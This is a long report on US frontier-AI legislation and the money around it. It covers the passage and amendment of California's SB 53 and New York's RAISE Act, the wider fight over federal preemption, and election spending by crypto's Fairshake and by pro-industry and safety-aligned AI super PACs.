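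*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, reported on 24 November that Obernolte still hoped the House would pass "the summer bill" before the new Congress begins. The article mentions $100 million a year for CAISI, which was in the June draft but not in H.R. 9925, so it is unclear which text he means. Either one would also have to pass the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes.

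Ted Lieu of California, whom House Democrats elected as their next caucus chair on 18 November, has long accepted that a reasonable federal standard could displace state rules. He now says he would reject a bill that bars states from exceeding federal standards, and he is drafting his own bill that would set minimum standards for testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

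At the December panel, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive AI law within a year. Schruers expected some movement but doubted it would be comprehensive. State frontier laws remain valid until Congress acts or a court accepts the administration's theories. Fiefia beat a Republican incumbent in the June primary and went on to win a Utah Senate seat. He plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session.

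## New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 in the legislatures

While Congress debated overriding state AI laws, California and New York each passed a successor to SB 1047. Scott Wiener's second attempt in California, SB 53, dropped the earlier bill's ban on releasing dangerous models. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a similar ban in June 2025, but gave it up in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul in December.

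### How SB 53 became a transparency law

SB 53 as enacted mainly keeps SB 1047's requirements that developers publish a safety plan and report incidents. It drops SB 1047's shutdown requirement, yearly audit and ban on risky releases. Developers have 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours, and fines no longer rise with the cost of training. Wiener also kept the whistleblower protections and a plan to give smaller developers and researchers access to computing power.

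Wiener weakened SB 53 further while it was before the legislature. Late amendments cut the fines, narrowed the whistleblower protections and removed outside audits, according to the San Francisco Public Press (2026). A grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism supported its reporting. Another late change requires developers to report stolen model weights only if the theft causes death or injury.

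Technology lobbyists had told Wiener that they disapproved of early versions of the bill, and industry representatives crowded the Capitol in the last weeks before the vote. The timing suggests that they got what they asked for, but nobody outside the legislature can compare their requests with the amendments the way researchers did for the EU's Code of Practice. Wiener did not answer a newspaper's request for his correspondence with the industry, and legislative officials declined to release it, which California's open-records law allows.

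Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. The company also spent $200,000 lobbying on it, according to the newspaper's reading of state records, though California does not require companies to break down their lobbying costs by bill.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. His main objection to SB 1047 had been that it covered only the largest models, but SB 53 also concentrates on the largest developers. The two bills differ far more in the duties they impose than in the models they cover, which suggests that the burden of those duties mattered more to him than his veto letter implied. In January 2026 he called the law "a template for the nation".

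### The RAISE Act as passed in June 2025

Assembly member Alex Bores, a former software engineer, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores said he wrote the bill because AI companies had not kept to the spirit of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. He sent the leading developers a draft about eight months before the vote and a second one that December. He said that some developers sent detailed comments, while venture capital groups in California declined to engage and later spent money to kill the bill.

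The legislature passed it on 12 June 2025. The text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to "large developers", meaning companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for training such models. Before deploying a model, a large developer had to:

- write a safety and security protocol, publish it with redactions and give the attorney general a nearly complete copy on request;
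- record its safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them;
- put in place safeguards against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human involvement.

If an unreasonable risk remained, the company could not deploy the model, and the attorney general could ask a court to enforce the ban. The act did not require outside audits or protect whistleblowers.

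### Six months of lobbying the governor

New York's procedure gave opponents of the RAISE Act a second chance to influence it after it passed. By long-standing agreement, the legislature sends a controversial bill to the governor only when she asks for it, and she can wait until the end of the year, according to the government-relations firm MultiState. She can also sign a bill on condition that legislators later change it through "chapter amendments", which they negotiate with her in private.

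The trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress urged Governor Hochul to veto the RAISE Act, and Chamber of Progress wrote that the bill lacked "a clear policy rationale". The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in 2025, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. One contract covered recruiting people to "champion responsible AI" and organising online petitions.

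The network also spent almost $60,000 on Google advertisements against the act, which appeared more than 6 million times, and at least $57,000 on Facebook advertisements that summer. Some of these offered a form letter to the governor, a method Andreessen Horowitz had used against SB 1047. The network also texted New Yorkers, asking them to oppose the bill.

The AI Alliance, which had also fought SB 1047, began advertising on 23 November. It spent between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than 2 million people, according to *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025). The alliance's members include New York University, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon as well as Meta and IBM. Field asked nine member universities and schools whether they knew about the campaign, and none had commented by publication.

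The AI Alliance published its case on a campaign page, and several of its claims do not match the bill:

- It said the act covered developers who spent more than $5 million on a model distilled from a frontier model. (Distillation trains a smaller model on a larger one's output.) The $5 million figure helped to define which *models* counted. A *developer* also had to have spent more than $100 million on frontier models in total.
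- It said there was no exception for research and development. Training and evaluating a model did not count as deploying it, although a company's other internal uses did.
- It called the act "far more onerous than any established framework globally". The EU's AI Act already regulated such risks from a much lower compute threshold, with potentially far larger fines.

The Alliance's argument about open models was better, and resembled the case against SB 1047's duty of reasonable care. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer would have had to judge whether the risk was "unreasonable", and could have been fined up to $10 million if a court disagreed. The bill limited this liability by counting harm by another person only if it was a foreseeable and probable result of the developer's conduct and reasonable precautions could have prevented it. But a cautious company might still have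 chosen not to publish its most capable model.

In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Gounardes's office claimed that opponents had spent "millions" but gave no breakdown. Transformer traced at least $300,000 to the American Innovators Network, which covered all its work on AI regulation in the state. The AI Alliance's advertisements add at most $25,000. The true total was higher, because Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). The super PAC network Leading the Future also began attacking Bores, by then a candidate for Congress, the week Hochul proposed her changes.

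Supporters had their own evidence of public backing, with 73 of 79 letters to legislators favouring the bill and a poll putting support among New Yorkers at 84%. As with the polling and form letters on SB 1047, neither figure shows how many people knew what the bill required.

Both sides also raised money for Hochul's re-election. Dayen reported in *The American Prospect* that Ron Conway, an investor who backs Leading the Future, and Tech:NYC, the city's technology trade group, held fundraisers for her. Bores co-hosted one that raised nearly $250,000. Unnamed sources told Dayen that Hochul had delayed the bill to collect from both camps. Her spokesperson said that donations "have no impact on government decisions". Since the bill's supporters gave too, the fundraisers alone are a poor explanation of why the result favoured its critics.

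### What changed before the signature

On 9 December Hochul returned the bill with its whole text crossed out and replaced, almost word for word, with SB 53. AI companies and start-ups had been urging her to bring it closer to California's law, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Her rewrite may have gone further than the local industry wanted, since sources told Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording. Hochul's signing memorandum gave a drafting reason for the changes, describing the bill's duties as broad and "without adequate specificity".

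The sponsors had ten days to negotiate and won back the 72-hour deadline, a higher fine for repeat violations and the duty to report when a company reasonably believes an incident has happened. Developers must also describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, rather than how they "approach" them as in Hochul's draft, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Hochul signed the June text on 19 December after legislative leaders agreed to replace it. The replacement is the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

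| Subject | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as agreed, December 2025 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing power, or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Developers with full duties | More than $100 million spent on computing power for frontier models | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | More than $500 million in yearly revenue |
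| Release of a model with unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation |
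| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |

The agreed text kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but narrowed which incidents developers must report. Under the June text, a developer that discovered a hacker had copied the weights of a model that can help design a biological weapon would have had to tell the state within 72 hours. Under the agreed text, the developer need not report the theft until it has led to a death or injury, when the state can no longer prevent the harm. Gounardes had worded the original clause to close this gap in California's law, but he told the San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office would not accept his view.

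The newspaper went too far in describing the new law as documentation after disasters, because developers must report certain deceptive behaviour by models even when nobody has been hurt. Large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The agreed text also defines a catastrophe more broadly than the June version did, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries instead of at least 100.

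Replacing the spending test with a revenue test mainly helps well-funded companies that sell little. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. If it trained a frontier model before earning much revenue, it would have only the lighter duties of smaller developers and would not need a safety plan.

The revised text also dropped the clause on distilled models, which the sponsors had written with the Chinese company DeepSeek in mind. "They just let China off the hook," one source told Lapowsky. But the June text would have covered a foreign developer only if the developer had also spent $100 million on frontier models, so neither version would have covered a company that distilled a model for $6 million and trained nothing else.

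Lapowsky noted that Hochul's first draft would largely have repeated duties that California's law already imposed on the largest developers, and one source saw little difference between signing it and vetoing it. The final version adds an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by charges on large developers. The office may write rules and consider further reporting requirements. California's law does not create a comparable regulator. How much New York's law adds will depend largely on whether the office uses those powers.

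Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The 90-day delay before the stricter June text took effect had ended on 19 March, so that version was nominally in force for eight days.

### The state bills of 2026

Utah's HB 286, which died after the White House called it "unfixable", used the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law. It would also have required child-protection plans for popular chatbots and let whistleblowers sue, according to Broadband Breakfast.

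Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5 although CCIA had asked him to veto it and warned of "a fragmented regulatory environment", Broadband Breakfast reported.

Illinois's SB 315 requires the yearly independent audits that California's legislators had removed from SB 53. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress 17 days after SB 315 became law, would have overridden that requirement.

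In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed two California bills on outside checks of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state.

Some opponents moved from trying to block bills to trying to shape them. In the summer and autumn of 2025, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress wanted the RAISE Act vetoed. By December, technology lobbyists were arguing that state laws should match, and Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the signed act as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". Once SB 53 had passed, companies had good reason to change tactics, because a second law in nearly the same words would add little to their burden, while a veto would have left Bores and Gounardes free to reintroduce the stricter version.

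The change was far from complete. Utah's bill died without a compromise, and CCIA was still asking for a veto in May 2026. Companies had also tried to shape laws before. OpenAI sought changes to the EU's AI Act in 2022, and Anthropic won amendments to SB 1047 in 2024. Accepting a state law did not settle the wider dispute. According to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), Leading the Future opposed the original RAISE Act and accepted the amended one. It still spent more than $7 million trying to keep Bores out of Congress.

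## From crypto's Fairshake to the first AI super PACs

Until the summer of 2025, opponents of frontier AI rules worked mainly through lobbyists, open letters, think tanks and online advertising. That August, some of them turned to elections and founded Leading the Future, the network that later spent millions to keep Alex Bores out of Congress. They took their plan from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC, Fairshake, had spent heavily on the 2024 elections. In 2025, Congress passed a law the industry wanted.

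### How Fairshake works

Fairshake registered with the FEC in March 2023 and raised $162.5 million for the 2024 elections, according to Citation Needed's *Follow the Crypto 2024*, a tracker that the researcher Molly White built from FEC data. Most of the money came from the crypto exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in crypto as well as AI. In the 2026 cycle these three gave $136.8 million (93%) of the $147.1 million that Fairshake's committees raised, according to Citation Needed's *FairShake*. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, was open about the purpose, telling Axios that "money moves the needle," as quoted in Public Citizen's *Cryptobros United*.

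Fairshake passes part of its money to Defend American Jobs, which backs Republicans, and part to Protect Progress, which backs Democrats. By October 2024 it had given them $39.5 million and $24.7 million respectively, The Washington Times (2024) reported. The industry wants new laws, and few pass the Senate without votes from both parties. Separate committees also let the same donors tailor their message to each party's voters. Crypto, AI and pro-Israel groups often tell Democratic voters that the candidate they back will stand up to Donald Trump, while the AI groups advertise Trump's endorsement to Republicans, according to The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives*.

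Fairshake's advertisements rarely mention crypto. Few people choose a senator based on the candidate's views on digital tokens, so Fairshake attacks or praises candidates on whatever subject it thinks will sway voters. People who see the advertisements may never learn which policy its funders care about.

Fairshake then picks one or two prominent critics and spends far more against them than a committee usually would. A loss removes one critic and warns the others, but the warning works only if the committee has enough money left to repeat the attack. White wrote in her newsletter that pro-crypto super PACs held $221 million at a point in the 2026 cycle when they had spent only $3 million. Fairshake (2026) reported to the FEC that it had $191.0 million on 1 January 2026, enough for 19 campaigns the size of its first big attack. Every critic in Congress therefore has reason to fear an attack,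 even if Fairshake targets only two of them.

### Katie Porter and Sherrod Brown

That first big attack came in February 2024 against Katie Porter, a Democratic House member running for the Senate in California. Fairshake accused her of taking campaign money from big banks, drug companies and oil companies, according to CoinDesk's *Crypto Political Group Fairshake Targets California Senate Candidate Katie Porter* (2024). White pointed out that one advertisement attacked her over contributions of $500, $2,000 and $2,900 from drug-company executives. Fairshake spent $10.0 million on its campaign, nearly 2,000 times the $5,400 total of those contributions. Porter's campaign replied that billionaires and corporate interests were trying to rig the primary with misinformation.

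Katie Porter finished third with 15% of the vote after polling well early on, according to the crypto site Coinlive, which retold an article from *The New Yorker*. The polls cannot isolate the effect of the advertising. But Fairshake gained from her defeat even if it had not caused it, because other politicians only had to believe that it had. When Porter blamed billionaires for her loss, Fairshake's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, answered, "Thank you, Katie Porter, for giving Fairshake credit for your loss," according to a watchdog report that a user copied to the forum PMBug. People familiar with the group told *The New Yorker* that its supporters did not care much about Porter and wanted to do more than damage her.

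Sherrod Brown of Ohio mattered directly to the industry because, as chair of the Senate Banking Committee, he controlled the agenda for crypto bills. He also wanted a crackdown on the use of cryptocurrency to fund terrorism and evade sanctions. Defend American Jobs spent $40.1 million to help his Republican challenger, Bernie Moreno, nearly all of it between 13 August and 12 September 2024, according to Sludge (2024). The $12 million figure often given in later articles covers only the initial purchase. Moreno won 50.2% to 46.4%.

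One senator quoted in Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* said the industry had "put Bernie Moreno in the Senate". That is possible, since Moreno won by less than four points, but Trump carried Ohio on the same day and the race drew more advertising than any previous Senate race.

The attack on Brown also strained the plan to befriend both parties. The investor Ron Conway, a large Democratic donor who had given Fairshake $500,000, was about to meet the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, to advance a crypto bill when Fairshake bought its first advertisements in Ohio. Conway broke with the group in an angry email, according to *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025). Fairshake's committees supported Democrats in other close Senate races that autumn, including Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona.

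### The GENIUS Act and the second Ohio campaign

The industry's main reward was the GENIUS Act of 2025, which regulates stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. Trump also appointed regulators friendly to crypto, and the government dropped enforcement actions against Coinbase and other companies. Fairshake was not solely responsible for these gains. Crypto companies and executives also gave $74 million to Trump's committees in the 2026 cycle, by White's count, and a president who favoured the industry might have done much of this anyway.

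The industry's larger bill, the Clarity Act, would have set rules for the whole crypto market. The House passed it in 2025, but it failed on a procedural vote in the Senate in September 2026. Democrats objected that it would let Trump profit personally from crypto, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Democratic sweep of Congress forces crypto lobby to rethink* (2026). Brown was by then running for Ohio's other Senate seat, and Fairshake soon committed $30 million to defeating him. It eventually spent $56.6 million in Ohio, about 40% more than in 2024.

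The table lists some of the network's largest campaigns. The 2024 sums come from Citation Needed's *Follow the crypto 2024* and the 2026 sums from the same project's page on Fairshake.

| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California Senate primary, 2024 | $10.0 million against Katie Porter | Porter lost |
| Ohio Senate, 2024 | $40.1 million for Bernie Moreno | Moreno won |
| Michigan Senate, 2024 | $10.0 million for Elissa Slotkin | Slotkin won |
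| Arizona Senate, 2024 | $10.0 million for Ruben Gallego | Gallego won |
| Illinois Senate primary, 2026 | $10.0 million against Juliana Stratton | Stratton won |
| Texas House primary, 2026 | $6.5 million for Christian Menefee | Menefee won |
| Nebraska Senate, 2026 | $13.5 million against Dan Osborn | Osborn lost |
| Ohio Senate, 2026 | $56.6 million for Jon Husted and against Sherrod Brown | Brown won |

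Brown beat Husted by 49.7% to 45.5%, with 97.3% of the vote counted, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms*. His earlier loss came in a year when Trump won the state, and this win came as Democrats took both chambers of Congress. The national swing can explain both results, while crypto money can explain only the loss, although Husted might have done worse without that money.

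Fairshake's overall record looks better than Ohio suggests. Its candidates had won 29 of 34 decided races when UA.News' *Brown wins in Ohio despite $60 million in crypto industry spending* reported Channel NewsAsia's count. But the group often backs incumbents who are likely to win anyway, so the success rate is weak evidence of its influence. It spent $154.5 million on 89 races in the 2026 cycle. It supported allies in both parties, but it spent $35.7 million against Democrats, $13.5 million against the independent Osborn and nothing against any Republican.

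Some evidence does fit the idea that the threat changes behaviour. During the 2026 campaign Brown told The New York Times that crypto "has a part, a role, in our economy", a milder line than he had taken as a committee chair. He may now lead the Senate Agriculture Committee, which also has jurisdiction over digital assets, and sources told The Block that he would be unlikely to introduce crypto legislation there (*Former Sen. Sherrod Brown defeats Jon Husted*, 2026). The industry counts 226 members of the incoming House as friendly to crypto and 106 as critical.

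### Leading the Future

Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future on 26 August 2025 and said it had $100 million. In its press release, the network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", along with politicians who support them, according to Fortune (2025). This wording names no bill, so a state legislator could not tell which vote would bring an attack. It has since become clearer that the network mainly wants one federal framework that overrides stricter state rules, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*.

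The network also copied Fairshake's organisation. The press release described a mix of federal and state super PACs and 501(c)(4) organisations, and promised scorecards for candidates. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group founded by Coinbase, already graded candidates and had given Husted an A and Brown an F. Vlasto, who had worked for Schumer and for New York's governor Andrew Cuomo, became one of the network's two strategists. He also stayed at Fairshake and was still speaking for it in January 2026, according to Axios' *Leading crypto PAC has already raised $193M for 2026* (2026). The other strategist, Zac Moffatt, runs Targeted Victory, a Republican digital campaign firm. Conway also returned as a donor, a year after his quarrel with Fairshake.

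The $100 million was partly a promise. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its first filing with the FEC, shows $50.1 million in donations by the end of 2025:

- Andreessen Horowitz's management company gave $25 million on 22 August, four days before the launch. The filing attributes half each to the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.
- Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each on 12 September.
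- Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, gave $100,000.

The filing lists the Brockmans as individual donors and does not list OpenAI, although trackers and newspapers often group the gift under the company's name.

Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million on 11 February 2026. Conway gave $500,000 in October 2025, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, gave $250,000 to one of the network's other committees. Citation Needed counts $80.8 million in total for the network's committees, of which Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans supplied $75 million, again about 93%. The venture firm has put twice as much into the AI network this cycle as the $24 million it gave to Fairshake.

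The main committee collects most of the money and passes it to Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. The smaller committees' own donor lists are therefore misleading. American Mission spent $16.3 million but raised only $250,000 from outside donors, all of it from Lonsdale. That is less than 2% of its spending.

The network added a committee called Building the Future in October 2026 to support candidates who favour data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. By 1 December the committee had spent $2.51 million, all on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

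Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4) arm, runs policy campaigns and recruits the public to support them. Its donors are not public, so outsiders cannot check all of the network's claims about its size. In April 2026 Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That is about $60 million more than its committees' public filings account for.

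### Meta's own committees

Instead of joining Leading the Future, Meta announced its own super PAC for California, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, on the same day in August 2025. In September it added the American Technology Excellence Project for races in other states. *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation as state policies mount* (Bellan, 2025) put the planned investment at "tens of millions" of dollars. According to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026), Meta had put $65 million into the two committees by February 2026. That is more than Andreessen Horowitz has given to Leading the Future.

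Meta said the spending was a defence against a flood of burdensome state AI bills. The American Technology Excellence Project also campaigns for parents to decide how their children use AI apps (Bowden, 2025, *Meta Launches Super PAC to Influence AI Regulation*). That message suits Meta, which runs social networks for teenagers and whose critics want legislators to set limits on children's use of AI apps.

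Leading the Future hopes that Congress will void state AI laws, whereas Meta is trying to influence the people who write them. Meta's plan made sense in the summer of 2025. The moratorium had failed only eight weeks before the company's announcement, so states would keep legislating for some time, and state races are cheaper than races for Congress. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a Meta-backed committee had spent more than $1.2 million on state-level races in Texas by the spring of 2026. Meta also funds two other committees, Forge the Future PAC and Making Our Tomorrow PAC, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). The FEC's figures for spending on federal candidates exclude campaigns for state office, so a tally of AI money based on them alone misses most of the campaign Meta planned.

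### Where AI differs from crypto

Fairshake's method works best when the public is not paying attention. A commentary in Talking Points Memo argues that lobbying is strongest on technical issues that most people neither know nor care about. As a contrast, it cites the Stop Online Piracy Act of 2012, which the film industry had persuaded most of Congress to support. The bill lost that support within days when technology companies and internet users campaigned against it.

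Stablecoin rules were well suited to lobbying. Banks were an organised opponent, because they feared that crypto companies would attract their depositors by paying rewards on stablecoins. But they wanted to change particular clauses rather than block a law altogether.

AI was already controversial when Leading the Future began, as the fight over the moratorium had just shown. Over the following year, anger grew about data centres and the threat to jobs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) quotes Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate spending in elections, as saying that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, which suggests that the networks had also noticed the public's hostility.

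Public hostility to an industry makes it harder for its super PACs to hide behind advertisements on other subjects, because an opponent can make the funder the issue. Even crypto faced this problem once voters knew about its spending. Stratton won her primary in Illinois after denouncing the "MAGA-backed crypto bros" who paid for the attacks on her, and in Ohio, Brown promised to take on the "crypto/data center crowd". Ravi Mangla of the Working Families Party, a progressive group that opposes these super PACs, argued that such attacks "tend to backfire" when voters learn where the money comes from. Stratton's race fits that claim, but Porter lost despite her complaints about billionaires.

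Leading the Future also had less money to intimidate politicians with. At the start of 2026, its main committee held $39.3 million, about a fifth of Fairshake's reserve. Unlike Fairshake, it faced a rival network with millions to spend. Public First set out within months to counter Leading the Future, so politicians who backed strict AI rules could now expect support as well as attacks. In New York, Public First's Democratic committee spent nearly $13.2 million supporting Bores.

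## Money from safety-aligned donors

Public First was the largest of several groups that spent safety-aligned money on the 2026 elections. By mid-October, AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). Public First and its two main allies, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, were founded in 2025 or 2026. But some of the donors come from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and who had funded election campaigns and policy work for several years.

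### Bankman-Fried, fellowships and SB 1047

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the crypto exchange FTX, was the movement's best-known donor in 2022. He supplied most of the money for Protect Our Future, a super PAC that campaigned on pandemic prevention and spent about $24 million in that year's Democratic primaries. The PAC spent at least $7 million of that supporting Carrick Flynn, who lost the primary for a House seat in Oregon.

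An opponent accused the committee of illegally coordinating with Flynn's campaign, which the committee denied. The campaign may have used "red-boxing", in which a candidate posts suggested wording in a marked box on a public website and a super PAC copies it without speaking to the campaign. The committee was already inactive when FTX collapsed that November. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

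In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, gives away much of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's fortune. It paid for the advisers through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which selects fellows and supports them while they work for the government, giving offices with few technical staff an expert at little cost.

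The lawmaker assigns the fellow's work, but only after the funder has decided that AI deserves the extra staff. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards speculative dangers and licensing rules that suited established developers. Two months later Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were also paying for AI fellows in Congress.

Safety-aligned donors had also funded a group that backed SB 1047. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit run by Dan Hendrycks, co-sponsored the bill, and Hendrycks advised on it. Open Philanthropy had given the centre more than $5 million in 2022. Hendrycks had also co-founded an AI-testing company that could have gained customers from mandatory audits. He gave up his shares in July 2024 after critics called this a conflict of interest.

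The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. It also lobbied in Brussels for the AI Act to cover general-purpose models. Its largest gift was cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the Ethereum blockchain, in 2021. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigned against the ten-year moratorium, works mainly on bills in Congress. Brad Carson, one of its founders, later set up Public First.

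### Public First's non-profit and three super PACs

Carson, a former Democratic representative from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican representative from Utah, founded Public First Action in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. They copied much of Leading the Future's structure, including separate super PACs for Democratic and Republican races. In February 2026 the group planned to back 30 to 50 candidates in state and federal elections, according to *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026).

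The table combines Anthropic's statements with Axios' reporting on the super PACs' filings in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) and an earlier article.

| Organisation | Legal form | Role | Known sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | 501(c)(4) organisation | Issue advertising, lobbying and gifts to the super PACs | $40 million from Anthropic; it names no other donors |
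| Public First | Super PAC | Races in both parties | About $3.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, including $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Super PAC | Democratic races | $3.3 million from Public First in the same quarter |
| Defending Our Values PAC | Super PAC | Republican races | Gifts of $1,000 to $100,000 from a few Anthropic and Adobe employees |

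Public First therefore passed nearly everything it raised that quarter to its Democratic affiliate, which was backing Alex Bores. Axios reported that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* cites The Hill's figure of $2.15 million from Anthropic employees alone, so the two accounts differ on how much came from employees of the other companies.

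Public First Action said on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, during which New York held its primary. Its organisers credited a backlash against the industry's super PACs, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). No public filing confirms the total.

Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* put Anthropic's share of the group's funding at half, apparently by dividing Anthropic's $40 million by the group's reported total of $80 million. But Anthropic announced the second $20 million of its donations three weeks after the group reported that total. If the total excluded the second gift, the group had raised at least $100 million and Anthropic's share was at most 40%.

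### The conditions on Anthropic's gifts

Anthropic (2026) announced the first $20 million on 12 February. It wanted Public First Action to promote transparency rules for frontier companies, export controls on AI chips, and regulation aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also wanted the group to oppose preemption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. The announcement set no limit on election spending. Journalists assumed the money was for campaigns, as the title of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) shows.

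In April, Anthropic told a reporter that it had barred Public First Action from using the gift "to influence federal elections". According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, neither organisation had mentioned the restriction before, and Anthropic did so only when asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. That ban is a plausible reason for the restriction. It does not cover executives' personal gifts, such as Amodei's.

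Anthropic (2026) stated the condition when it announced the second $20 million on 21 July. It described the condition more broadly than it had in April, saying that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate for "federal, state, or local office".

The condition still lets the group spend the money near an election in many ways. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking viewers to call and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". Transformer noted that tax law may not treat such issue advertising as political activity.

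Anthropic's money could also let the group spend more of other donors' money on elections. A 501(c)(4) organisation may not make election work its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that election spending must stay below half of the total. If the group spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it could spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections and stay under that limit. Transformer cautioned that the group might have to stay well below half.

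The misunderstanding probably helped Public First in its first months. Politicians who believed that a fast-growing AI company would pay for their defence had less reason to fear Leading the Future, and other donors had more reason to join. Public First did not prove to be the "paper tiger" that Transformer suggested in April it might be without Anthropic's money. By its own figures, it put more than $63 million into the midterms, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won, according to NDTV Profit.

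### Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together

Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, two Democratic operatives, launched Guardrails Alliance on 18 June 2026 with money from technology workers, labour unions and parents. It had about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million for the elections, according to Constantin's *Guardrails Alliance* (2026). By October its super PAC and 501(c)(4) organisation had raised $11.7 million. The group drew on discontent among employees of AI companies, whose pressure also helped persuade Greg Brockman to cancel a second $25 million gift to Leading the Future that autumn.

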